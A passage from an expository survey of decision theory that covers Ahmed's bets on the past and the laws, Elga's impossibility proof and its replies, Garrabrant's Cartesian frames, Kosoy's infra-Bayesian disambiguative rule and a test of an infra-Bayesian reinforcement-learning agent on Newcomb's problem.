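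Schwarz is an exception. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, his commentary on Ahmed's later book, he leans towards raising the hand and suspects that the wording of the bet misleads people. If P is the proposition that the past will cause you to lower your hand, you can make it false by raising your hand. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching your hand, your payoff depends on your hand and not on the past. CDT recommends lowering your hand in both versions. It recommends raising it only if the payoff depends on a physical description of the distant past. That case looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, so the bet may only repeat the old disagreement over it.

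### A bet on the laws

Schwarz finds another of Ahmed's cases, published in 2013, much harder to answer. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) retell it with a scientist who is finishing a paper and is 99% sure that a particular deterministic theory is true. She must either endorse or deny the theory in her conclusion, and she cares only about being right. She should clearly endorse it, and most causal theorists agree.

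But consider what would happen, by Lewis's account, if she did otherwise:

- If the theory is true and she is going to endorse it, she would also have been right to deny it. The past would have been the same and a miracle would have changed her act, so the theory would have been false.
- If the theory is true and she is going to deny it, she will be wrong. But she would also have been wrong to endorse it, because it would then have been false.
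- If the theory is false, we can assume that it would be false whatever she did, so she would be right to deny it.

Denial would therefore be right whenever endorsement would be, and also whenever the theory is false. If she is equally likely to endorse or deny the theory when it is true, endorsement has a 49.5% chance of being right and denial a 50.5% chance. So CDT, stated with these counterfactuals, recommends denying a theory that she is 99% sure is true. If a colleague asked why she denied it, she would have to say that she believes the theory, but that it would have been false if she had endorsed it.

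Williamson and Sandgren note that Lewis's own formula gives the sensible answer if the dependency hypotheses are "the theory is true" and "the theory is false". Endorsement is then right with probability 0.99 and denial with probability 0.01. As with the hidden states in Newcomb's problem, CDT's recommendation depends on how one first divides up the possibilities.

The philosopher Cian Dorr argues that if you had acted differently, the laws would have been the same, but the microscopic details of the past would have been slightly different all the way back. This gives the right answer about the theory, but Williamson and Sandgren reply with a bet on history. Suppose you must endorse or deny the claim that the universe was once in a particular state, and you are nearly certain that it was. If the past would have been different had you acted differently, the earlier argument applies to the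 past instead of the laws, and CDT permits you to deny the claim even though you are nearly certain it is true.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory of counterfactuals will handle every case, a question these replies leave open. The proof covers every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that you perform it. Supposing an act means replacing your probabilities with new ones that make the act certain. EDT and CDT use different rules for this replacement, and the proof allows any rule.

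Let D be a deterministic theory that you think more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was one which, together with D, entails that you now raise your hand. You face one of two problems, with the same two acts and the same initial probabilities in each:

- **Betting on the laws.** You get 1 if you raise your hand and D is true, or if you keep it down and D is false. Otherwise you get nothing.
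- **Newcomb on the past.** You get a large prize M if H is true, whatever you do, and a small prize T if you keep your hand down.

It seems obvious that you should raise your hand in the bet on the laws. In Newcomb on the past, H corresponds to the full box, so a causal theorist should say that you should keep your hand down.

Two combinations are impossible. You can't raise your hand if D is true and H is false, and you can't keep it down if both are true. A supposition must therefore give these combinations a probability of zero. Letters stand for the other probabilities:

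| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

1. In the bet on the laws, raising your hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f. To favour raising it, a theory needs a > d + f.
2. In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. To favour keeping it down however small T is compared with M, a theory needs d ≥ a + b.
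3. Together these give a > d + f ≥ a + b + f, so b + f would have to be less than zero. Probabilities cannot be negative, so no theory of this kind gives both answers.

EDT avoids the contradiction by recommending that you raise your hand in both problems. A causal theorist has to give up one of the two answers, or stop valuing acts by supposition. Elga, a causal theorist himself, finds all three hard to give up and does not choose between them.

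He also proves that no rule of supposition can hold both the past and the laws fixed for someone who thinks D more likely than not. If you suppose that you raise your hand, D can be true only if H is true, so D is at most as probable as H. If you suppose that you keep it down, D can be true only if H is false, so D is at most as probable as not-H. If neither supposition changes the probability of D or H, D's probability is at most one half.

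### The laws as a predictor

Fusco accepts the algebra but denies that it shows CDT to be at fault. She treats the laws as a predictor that, given a full description of the early universe, predicts what you will do. You can be confident that D is the true theory and still have no idea what it predicts, because nobody knows the early universe in enough detail. But you are sure that the true laws predict whatever you end up doing. As you lean towards an act, you therefore become more confident that the laws predicted it, and this can change the causal value of your options, as it did for Tereza when she met Death.

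In one of her examples, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. An excellent predictor has left $10 for you in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. At first you are 75% sure that you will stay, and so 75% sure that she predicted it. Staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. The more you lean towards staying, the better it looks, until you are certain that you will stay.

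Suppose that a different predictor put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay in Hoboken, and that you can collect another $5 only by going to Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, and under CDT going is worth $5 more than staying, whatever you believe. As the bus takes you to Secaucus, you become certain that the predictor foresaw your trip and that the $20 is not in your account.

The same initial beliefs lead you to stay in one problem and go in the other, and you finish with opposite beliefs about what the predictor expected. Fusco argues that Elga's proof shows only that nobody can make both of the causal theorist's choices while calculating with the same probabilities. To refute CDT, Elga would have to show that nobody who *starts* with the same probabilities can make both choices. She argues that someone can, because the prizes on offer change what you expect to do, and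 therefore what you think the laws predicted, before you act.

Elga might insist that you face both problems at once. Fusco answers that you would then face a single new problem, in which you add the prizes together:

| | Predictors expected Hoboken | Predictors expected Secaucus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so this is no longer a Newcomb problem, and a causal theorist can consistently recommend either act. The same is true of Elga's two problems combined, unless the small prize T is worth more than being right about the laws.

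Fusco also departs from Skyrms's account of deliberation. On that account, an agent with $10 waiting in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus stays in Hoboken for the $10 if she starts out 75% sure of staying. Fusco would also allow her to go to Secaucus, even though her expected winnings, averaged over what she might do, would fall from $6.56 to $6 before rising to $15 as she became surer of going. Fusco requires only that an act look at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is sure that she will perform it.

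However, unlike in Elga's problems, the payoffs in the New Jersey examples depend on a prediction, which you can hold fixed while supposing that you prove it wrong. In the bet on the laws, the payoff depends on whether the theory is true. Suppose you are fully inclined to endorse the theory and are 99% sure that it is true. To check that endorsing it is the best choice, you still have to suppose that you keep your hand down. If you hold the past fixed, the theory would then be false, so you would be certain to be right in denying it, compared with 99% for endorsing it. You get the right answer only if you hold the laws fixed and let the past change. In Newcomb on the past, you need to hold the past fixed and let the laws change, because if the past could change, raising your hand would get you the large prize.

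Allowing beliefs to change therefore blocks Elga's proof, but does not by itself give both of the causal theorist's answers. Fusco takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different, and believes you can decide what to do without knowing which. That is true in the New Jersey case, but in the bet on the laws your choice depends on which would have been different.

### Holding both fixed, at a price

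Williamson and Sandgren want a causal theorist to hold both the past and the laws fixed. No possible world does this while the agent chooses differently, so they add impossible ones. In the nearest world where the scientist denies the theory, the past and the laws are the same as in ours, even though together they entail that she endorses it. The theory is still true there, so her denial is wrong. Endorsement is then right exactly when the theory is true, so CDT recommends it.

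This approach has to use a world that contains a contradiction. Williamson and Sandgren therefore need a further rule, that the nearest worlds contain as few impossibilities as possible, so that not everything is true there. Schwarz, who had suggested a similar repair, asked how anyone could assign a value to an outcome in which contradictory things are true. FDT has the same difficulty with logical counterfactuals, because it supposes a different output from the same procedure, much as this approach supposes a different act given the same past and laws.

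Readers who dislike impossible worlds can instead take the scientist to be betting on whether the theory is true of the *actual* world. Whether it is true of the actual world does not change when she imagines acting differently. But Williamson and Sandgren must then say that a bet on the theory in the ordinary sense is not a genuine decision.

Either repair makes other cases worse. Suppose someone offers you a bet on whether you will actually take that same bet. Taking it costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't, and declining it pays nothing. You think there is only a 10% chance that you will take it. If you hold fixed whether you actually take the bet while supposing that you take it, it seems to be worth 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89, although nobody could win it. CDT still recommends that Suzie raise her hand.

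To deal with such cases, they add a rule from *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020). When valuing an act, you ignore any outcome you know would break the laws of nature, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Suzie ignores the $10 prize for raising her hand and the $10 loss for lowering it. Raising is then worth −$1 and lowering $1, so she lowers her hand.

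These figures are exactly EDT's. Sandgren and Williamson still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because proving an ordinary predictor wrong breaks no law. Ahmed also describes a case in which the laws leave room for chance. Suppose that some past state Q is 80% likely if Suzie lowers her hand and 20% likely if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q held and loses $1 if not, while lowering pays $1 if Q held and loses $3 if not. She should expect to lose 20 cents if she raises her hand and gain 20 cents if she lowers it. No outcome would break the laws, so the new rule ignores none of them, and the theory agrees with ordinary CDT that she should raise her hand. The theory therefore takes account of what an act reveals about the past only when the evidence is conclusive, however strong it is otherwise.

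### A dispute about what to hold fixed

Suzie is part of her world. Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree about the physics, what the laws entail and every probability, and still disagree about whether she should raise her hand. Her world does not need to contain a copy or simulation of her, because the past and the laws take the place of the predictor. She could also be logically omniscient, since her ignorance is about what the distant past was like, not about what follows from it. So the dispute does not depend on the agent being outside the world.

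Determinism challenges the part of the separation assumption called given options. The table lists two acts, but the past and the laws allow only one. According to Fusco, Joyce concludes that if the deterministic theory is true, you are not really facing a decision, so you should consider only the cases in which it is false. Fusco is sympathetic but thinks you still face a decision as long as you can choose which act you will justifiably believe is the possible one.

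Determinism also makes the causal theorist's position harder to state. In Newcomb's problem, she could treat her act as independent of its causes when comparing options, without contradicting her other beliefs. Elga's result implies that someone who thinks a deterministic theory more likely than not cannot hold fixed everything she can't affect, unless she allows impossible worlds. She therefore has to say which of those facts she won't hold fixed. McNamara (2024), in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, lets the answer vary with the context. Elga had mentioned such an approach, and warned that it is not obvious what to hold fixed when a single choice combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

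Evidential theorists do not have to decide this, but Schwarz has a problem case for them too. You have excellent evidence both for a deterministic theory and for a description of the early universe that, together with the theory, entails that you will lower your arm. You accept the claim that both are true by lowering your arm, and reject it by raising your arm. If you raise your arm, the claim must be false, so you are certain to be right, whereas if you lower it you are only nearly certain to be right. EDT therefore recommends rejecting a claim for which you have excellent evidence. An evidential theorist can reply that anyone who raises her arm will be right. But Schwarz thinks you should accept the claim, and considers restoring Savage's separation between acts and states of the world, which Jeffrey had removed. "Both are true" could then be a state in which raising your arm gives the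 wrong answer, even though you could never raise it in that state.

In *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), Boris Kment argues that whether you should follow EDT or CDT depends on whether you think the facts you cannot affect determine your act. His account is meant to give the right answers both in Newcomb's problem and in Ahmed's bets. But a causal theorist who would raise her hand in the bet on the past, as Schwarz is inclined to do, will see no reason to switch theories because the prediction comes from the laws of nature.

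## Theories that do not fix the boundary in advance, from 2020

Suzie's bet, Newcomb's problem and the two bills on the table each come with a list of acts and a list of states. Whoever poses such a problem has already decided which part of the world is the agent. Scott Garrabrant, co-author of "Embedded Agency", and Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, instead start from a set of possible worlds and add the agent afterwards. Garrabrant allows many ways of dividing the same worlds between an agent and its environment. Kosoy represents an agent only by the worlds that fit each of its policies.

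### One set of worlds, many frames

Garrabrant published his theory in 2020, in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of ways the agent can be, a set of ways the environment can be, and a function that takes one member of each set and returns a possible world. You can draw a small frame as a table. In Garrabrant's example, the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella and the environment determines the weather:

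| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant's frame looks like one of Savage's tables without the values and probabilities. But Savage treats the division into acts and states as basic, whereas Garrabrant treats the worlds as basic and a frame as one way of dividing them up. He also works out what the agent can do and what it can know from the table, rather than assuming that the agent has outputs, such as movements of its mouth, or inputs, such as the light reaching its eyes.

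A property of the world, such as "it is raining", corresponds to the set of worlds that have it. The agent can *ensure* a property if some row has it in every cell, and can *prevent* it if some row has it in no cell. It *controls* the property if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but it can neither ensure nor prevent rain. It can ensure it stays dry by carrying the umbrella, but it can't ensure it gets wet, because the sun may shine. So it does not control whether it stays dry.

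A small change to the table can remove control altogether. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent no longer controls even whether it has an umbrella. It regains control if we assume there is no meteor, which means deleting the column.

To *observe* a property, in Garrabrant's sense, is to be able to make any choice depend on it. For any two options a and b, the agent must also have an option that matches a in worlds with the property and b in worlds without it. The agent in the table can't observe rain, because no row means "umbrella only if it rains". If it can look out of the window before choosing, it gains two rows and can observe rain:

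| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant proves that if a frame has at least one column, its agent cannot observe any property it controls. Suppose that in some column, option a leads to a world with a given property and option b leads to a world without it. If the agent could observe the property, it would have an option c that matches b when the property holds and a when it does not. If c leads to a world with the property in that column, that world must be b's, which lacks it. If c leads to a world without the property, that world must be a's, which has it. Both cases are contradictory, so an observable property must hold throughout a column or nowhere in it. The environment alone then determines whether the property holds, so the agent does not control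 it.

This has an odd consequence in problems with predictors. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts the million in one box only if it expects you to take just that box when you see it full. If the agent in the frame is your policy and the prediction always matches it, you control whether the box is full. The theorem then implies that you cannot observe that it is full, even though you can see the money. In a different frame, the columns are "full" and "empty" and you can choose differently in each, so you can observe the contents but not control them. A person who sees the million and takes both boxes is reasoning in this second frame. Garrabrant's definitions apply equally well to both frames.

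### A team or one of its members

In his Alignment Newsletter summary, Rohin Shah uses sport to show how one event can have several frames. If the agent is a whole team, the environment is the playing field and the other team. If the agent is one player, her teammates are part of the environment too.

In Shah's smaller example, Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the only thing that matters is whether somebody presses it. The team as a whole can press it or leave it alone, and the environment has nothing to add, so the team controls the button. For Alice alone, Bob belongs to the environment:

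| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice does not press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that somebody presses the button, but she cannot prevent it, so she does not control whether anyone does. The same is true of Bob. The team can do both, so it controls something that none of its members controls.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) present the theory to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames*, focusing on subagents. One kind of subagent is a member of a team, whose frame treats the other members' choices as part of the environment. The other kind faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options, like a driver who has promised not to take the country road. In this sense, an agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of the agent it was before. They prove that you can reach any subagent by removing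 some of the larger agent's options and then moving some of its remaining choices into the environment.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players are exact copies, so of the four combinations of acts, only "both cooperate" and "both defect" can happen. A frame can treat the pair as one agent with those two options, and this agent controls whether both cooperate. But if one twin's act is the row and the other's is the column, the table has four cells, and a frame must assign a world to each. In two of those cells, exact copies act differently, which is the impossibility that Soares and Fallenstein found in CDT's argument for defection.

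The frame with one twin as the agent suits a causal theorist, while the frame with both twins as the agent suits a defender of FDT, who chooses for every copy of the procedure. Demski and Garrabrant had described the difference as cutting one piece out of the world or several. Cartesian frames formalize both descriptions and allow us to compare what each agent controls, but they contain no rule for deciding which agent you are.

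### A table without probabilities

Philosophers have mostly studied how to evaluate a given list of acts. Garrabrant and colleagues study the acts themselves. They think this will help with Savage's problem of small worlds, which is that the best act in a simple description of a decision may not be the best in a more detailed one. Their theory keeps track of how such descriptions relate to each other. For example, suppose the possible outcomes in a frame are that you get an apple, an orange or chocolate. If you like the two fruits equally, you can replace both with "2" and chocolate with "3", then merge any columns that have become identical.

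When they turn to Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant and colleagues use it only to illustrate a frame. Their rows are "one box" and "two boxes", and their columns say whether the opaque box contains money. These are the columns a causal theorist would choose, and taking both boxes pays more in each. If the predictor is perfect, one could instead draw a frame with a single column, "the prediction is right":

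| | Prediction right |
|---|---|
| Take one box | box full, $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | box empty, $1,000 |

In this frame, the agent controls whether the box is full. Nozick made the same change to Savage's table in 1969, and it still reverses the recommendation.

Neither EDT nor CDT can be stated in the framework as it stands, because a frame contains no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a probability measure over environments to future work. That measure alone would bring back Savage's formula, in which each column has the same probability whichever row you choose. The recommendation in Newcomb's problem would then depend entirely on how the columns were defined. Representing Jeffrey's theory would also require probabilities for the rows, or for whole worlds.

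Garrabrant hopes that frameworks of this kind will eventually remove the question of EDT versus CDT, but Cartesian frames are a theory of what an agent *could* do, not what it should do. Their "most fundamental building block" is an agent that can freely choose from a set of options. Shah concludes that the theory does not apply directly to a world governed by deterministic laws. It describes what agency looks like from the inside. Suzie's frame has a row for raising her hand and a row for lowering it, although the past and the laws permit only one. A Cartesian frame therefore makes the boundary movable but still takes the agent's options as given, wherever one draws the boundary.

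### Policies as sets of worlds

In 2025, at a conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University, Kosoy presented a formalism that can express EDT, CDT, FDT and a theory of her own. It starts with a set of possible worlds, a set of policies, and a loss for each world, which is a number measuring how bad that world is. It also specifies which worlds *fit* each policy, meaning the worlds in which the agent does nothing that the policy forbids.

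This resembles Jeffrey's treatment of acts as propositions, except that the propositions now concern policies and can overlap, because a policy covers situations that may never arise. For example, "take an umbrella if the forecast is rain" and "never take an umbrella" both fit a world in which the forecast is sun and you leave the umbrella at home.

FDT needs one more ingredient, which is a probability distribution over worlds for each policy. Let F(w; π) be the probability of world w on the supposition that your policy is π. Every world with a positive probability must fit π. FDT chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss:

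FDT: the π that minimizes Σ_w F(w; π) · loss(w)

Kosoy calls a problem *formally causal* if, for any two policies π and ρ, every set of worlds X that fits both has the same probability under both, so that F(X; π) = F(X; ρ). The policies can therefore make a difference only by leading the agent to act differently. The umbrella policies meet this condition as long as nobody bases the forecast on what you would do.

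She proves that EDT agrees with FDT in every formally causal problem that can be laid out as a tree of decision points. CDT agrees too if its causal reading of the problem does not distinguish your actual policy from the one you are supposing. These conditions all hold in ordinary decisions, so the three theories agree there.

### Two copies of the chooser in Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is formally causal. The agent makes its choice in every world, so no world fits both "take one box" and "take both boxes". The condition for being formally causal concerns only worlds that fit both policies, so it is met automatically. EDT and FDT both recommend taking one box, as the theorem requires.

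CDT differs because of how it reads the problem. In Kosoy's version, a causal reading takes two policies as inputs, the one the agent actually has and the one it is supposing. Let K(w; π, ρ) be the probability of world w when the actual policy is π and the supposed policy is ρ, and let b(π) be the agent's probability that π is its actual policy. Then:

CDT: the ρ that minimizes Σ_w Σ_π b(π) · K(w; π, ρ) · loss(w)

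When the two policies are the same, K must equal F. When they differ, the usual causal reading of Newcomb's problem lets the actual policy determine the prediction and the supposed policy determine the act. With a perfect predictor, the payouts are:

| | Suppose you take one box | Suppose you take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You actually take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You actually take both boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

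This is the original table for Newcomb's problem turned on its side, with "box full" and "box empty" replaced by facts about the chooser. If y is her probability that she actually takes one box, then the expected value of supposing that she takes one box is $1,000,000y, and the expected value of supposing that she takes both is $1,000 more. FDT compares only the two cells where the actual and supposed policies match, which are worth $1,000,000 and $1,000.

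The disagreement between CDT and its rivals thus comes from the cells where the policies differ, in which the predictor has read one copy of the policy while another copy acts. A critic of CDT will say that these cells describe nothing, because there is only one chooser. A causal theorist will say that they describe how she would have fared had she acted differently with the same money in front of her, which is what she wants to know. Both can state their case in the notation of Kosoy's formalism, but the formalism takes the causal reading as an input and does not show which reading is correct.

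### XOR blackmail

The letter about termites, where an honest predictor demands $1,000, shows EDT and CDT the other way round. Decision theorists call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the letter goes only to payers without termites and refusers with them. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through a version in which the chance of termites is 1% and the damage would cost $1,000,000:

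| Policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if a letter comes | letter, lose $1,000 | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if a letter comes | no letter, lose nothing | letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing saves $990 on average, so FDT recommends it, while EDT recommends paying once the letter has come.

This problem is not formally causal. The world "no letter, termites" fits both policies, since someone who receives no letter has nothing to pay or refuse. But its probability is 1% for a payer and zero for a refuser. The probability of this world thus depends on the policy even though the agent never acts on the policy there, so the theorem does not guarantee that EDT will agree with FDT.

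CDT agrees with FDT in XOR blackmail even though the problem fails the condition. On the natural causal reading, the agent's actual policy and the termites determine whether a letter comes, and the supposed policy determines only whether the agent pays. Under a supposed policy of paying, the agent therefore loses $1,000 whenever a letter comes, and the termites are unaffected. CDT separates the actual and supposed policies in this problem too, but the separation does no harm by FDT's standard. The predictor's response to the policy changes who receives the letter but not who has termites, whereas in Newcomb's problem that response is worth a million dollars to the chooser.

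EDT and CDT can also both fail by this standard. In one of Kosoy's examples, a predictor tosses a coin and shows you the result, and you press button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects you would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. The policy "always press A" earns $4. But if you think all your policies are equally likely, you give yourself only a one in three chance of pressing A after the other result. A is then worth $1.33 under both EDT and CDT, so both recommend C. They may keep recommending C even when you correctly expect to press it, because that expectation lowers A's expected value further.

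### Striking out contradictions

Kosoy's own theory came out of a different problem, which is how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, she explains that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it must be more complex than any of them and therefore too big to fit into its own hypothesis space. No one could tell it what it is going to do either, because it might do the opposite. Kosoy compares this to the paradoxes of self-reference in logic.

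Her response, infra-Bayesianism, drops the requirement that an agent give a probability to everything, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a set of probability distributions without assigning probabilities to them, and it judges a policy by the worst result that the set allows. It can therefore know a few regularities about a world too large for it to model and leave the rest unspecified, which gives up part of the assumption of logical omniscience.

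Applied to problems with predictors, the approach gives what Kosoy calls disambiguative decision theory. The agent is completely uncertain which policy the predictor has in mind and gives the possibilities no probabilities. To evaluate a policy π, it considers each policy ρ that the predictor might have foreseen, and strikes out every world that does not fit π. Those worlds are contradictions, so they count as a loss of zero. It then takes the largest loss that remains:

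Disambiguative rule: the π that minimizes max_ρ Σ F(w; ρ) · loss(w), summed over the worlds w that fit π

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let the loss be the amount by which your winnings fall short of $1,000,000. Suppose you take one box. If the predictor predicted this, the loss is zero. If it predicted that you would take both, your act contradicts the prediction and the loss is also zero. Suppose instead you take both. If the predictor predicted this, the loss is $999,000. If it predicted that you would take one, there is a contradiction and the loss is zero. The worst-case loss is therefore zero for taking one box and $999,000 for taking both, so the rule recommends taking one.

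By the same calculation, an agent should refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. A payer's expected loss is $10,990 in the worst case, where the predictor expected her to pay, while a refuser's is $10,000 whichever policy the predictor expected.

The rule resembles EDT, which also discards worlds that do not fit the act under consideration. But EDT then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which causes the division by zero when an act has no chance of occurring. The disambiguative rule does not rescale, so it avoids this problem. It also needs no probabilities for the agent's own policies, which Spohn thought a deliberating agent could not have. The world can therefore contain predictions of the agent without the agent having to predict itself. But the rule still starts from a fixed set of policies, as the other theories do.

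A causal theorist will reject the step that rules out worlds. She thinks she should consider the possibility that the box is full and she takes both, which would give her $1,001,000. In the model of Newcomb's problem in *Formalizing Newcombian problems*, that payout can never happen, because taking both boxes when the predictor expected one leads to a contradiction. The model therefore assumes that the choice and the contents must match, and the rule's conclusion follows from that assumption.

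### When the rule works

The disambiguative rule matches FDT's recommendations on a wider range of problems than EDT or CDT does, but it has limits. Kosoy calls a problem *pseudocausal* if decisions in situations that have no chance of arising make no difference. More exactly, if every world that could result from policy ρ also fits policy π, then π and ρ must have the same distribution over worlds. Every formally causal problem is pseudocausal, and so are XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

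The transparent version of Newcomb's problem described earlier is not. Suppose you always take both boxes when the million is missing, and are deciding what to do if you see it. If your policy is to take both, the predictor leaves the box empty, and you never reach the situation in which your policies differ. An agent who would have taken only the full box could have lived through the same events. Yet for that agent the box would have been full. The four cases compare as follows when the predictor is perfect:

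| Problem | Formally causal? | Pseudocausal? | CDT | EDT | Disambiguative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes | yes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| XOR blackmail | no | yes | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | no | yes | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Transparent boxes | no | no | both boxes | undefined | indifferent |

With transparent boxes, EDT cannot assign a value to taking both boxes when the million is there, because the predictor ensures that this never happens. The disambiguative rule is indifferent for another reason. An agent willing to take only the full box must still consider that the predictor may have expected it to take both and left that box empty. Nothing the agent then did would contradict the prediction, so its worst-case loss is $999,000, the same as for an agent who would take both.

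A little noise changes this if the problem is repeated. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake 10% of the time when it expects you to take both. If losses are measured from $1,001,000, which is now a possible payout, both policies have a worst-case loss of $900,000 in a single round. Over two rounds, an agent who takes only the predictor's box whenever it is full contradicts the pessimistic hypothesis unless the box is empty both times, which has a probability of 0.81. This agent's worst-case average loss per round is $810,000, while an agent who takes both still faces $900,000. As the number of rounds grows, the first agent's worst-case average loss per round approaches $1,000.

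Kosoy's main theorem generalizes this to *stable* problems, a slightly wider class than the pseudocausal ones. In a stable problem, some policy is best by FDT's standard, and every policy whose results would all fit that policy is equally good. The disambiguative rule and FDT agree on any stable problem once it is repeated enough times. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* gives a related result for learning agents and describes the approach as an approximation to FDT that could run as code.

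Kosoy acknowledges that adding the same amount to the loss in every world can change what the disambiguative rule recommends, although it makes no difference to EDT, CDT or FDT. Contradictions still count as a loss of zero, so they look better when the other losses increase. As the amount grows, the rule approaches an idealized version that uses only predictions the policy is certain not to contradict. This version doesn't depend on the amount added, but a tiny chance of contradiction can change its recommendation completely, and Kosoy thinks this makes it incompatible with learning.

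### A standard that does not rely on FDT

These comparisons use FDT as the standard for judging other theories, but Kosoy thinks FDT is fundamentally ill-defined because it is unclear how to make its logical counterfactuals rigorous. She recognized that this casts doubt on the standard and proposed a different test.

In her precommitment games, an agent can bind itself to a policy before it faces a problem. A theory is stable in such a game if, by the theory's own standard, leaving the choice open is at least as good as committing to any policy. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem because a CDT agent that can bind itself before the prediction will commit to taking one box. EDT fails it in XOR blackmail because an EDT agent that can bind itself before any letter arrives will commit to refusing to pay.

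Kosoy proves that EDT is stable in formally causal precommitment games, and that the idealized version of her own rule is stable in pseudocausal ones. She marked her first treatment of CDT as problematic and replaced it with one based on causal graphs. There she proves that CDT is stable in games she calls trivial, which are roughly those where a precommitment directly affects only the agent's own later decisions.

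An advantage of the test is that you can apply it without knowing what logical counterfactuals are. You only need to check whether an agent following each theory would want to bind its future choices. However, two-boxers see no conflict between binding yourself before the prediction and taking both boxes after it. Stability is a reason to prefer one theory only if you already assume that a rational agent would not want to bind itself, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

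### A working infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first program that learns and chooses by infra-Bayesian rules, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards. The researchers first confirmed that their program behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when its set of distributions has only one member.

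Another test used two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of inflicting a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents did, and some of them were badly mistaken. Regret here is how much less an agent can expect to earn than someone who knew the true world. These are the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the highest expected reward:

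| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Preparing for the worst protected the agent from a bad prior, but when the world was usually safe, that agent lost far more than the Bayesian agent did. No machine in this test predicts or models the agent, so the results are relevant to handling ignorance but not to the dispute between EDT and CDT.

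Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average reward works out at:

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The agent's expected payoff increases with p, its probability of taking one box, when the predictor's accuracy α is above 0.55. The agent should therefore always take one box above that threshold and always take both below it. With an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent consistently chose the better policy.

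According to the paper, the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms agents that follow classical decision theories, but Aryal and colleagues did not run a CDT or an EDT agent. They argue that CDT would take both boxes, and that EDT would take one "for a different reason", without modelling the causal structure correctly. The agent switches at a predictor accuracy of 0.55, exactly where EDT would switch by Lewis's formula (1 + r)/2 with a prize ratio r of one tenth. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the infra-Bayesian agent from an evidential one. The agent also did not have to discover how the predictor works, because the programmers gave it the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy.

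It does not test CDT fairly either. In every round, the program passes the agent's policy to the environment, and the predictor reads that policy before predicting. A causal theorist who could set her policy before the predictor read it would also choose to take one box if the predictor were accurate enough.

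## Whether the dispute is now about what an agent is, from 2021

In a Cartesian frame, the boundary can go around one twin or both, but the frame contains no rule for choosing which. In 2021, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where FDT began, said that this choice had been FDT's main subject all along. They were talking to Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published the conversation as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*.

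### Three choices instead of one

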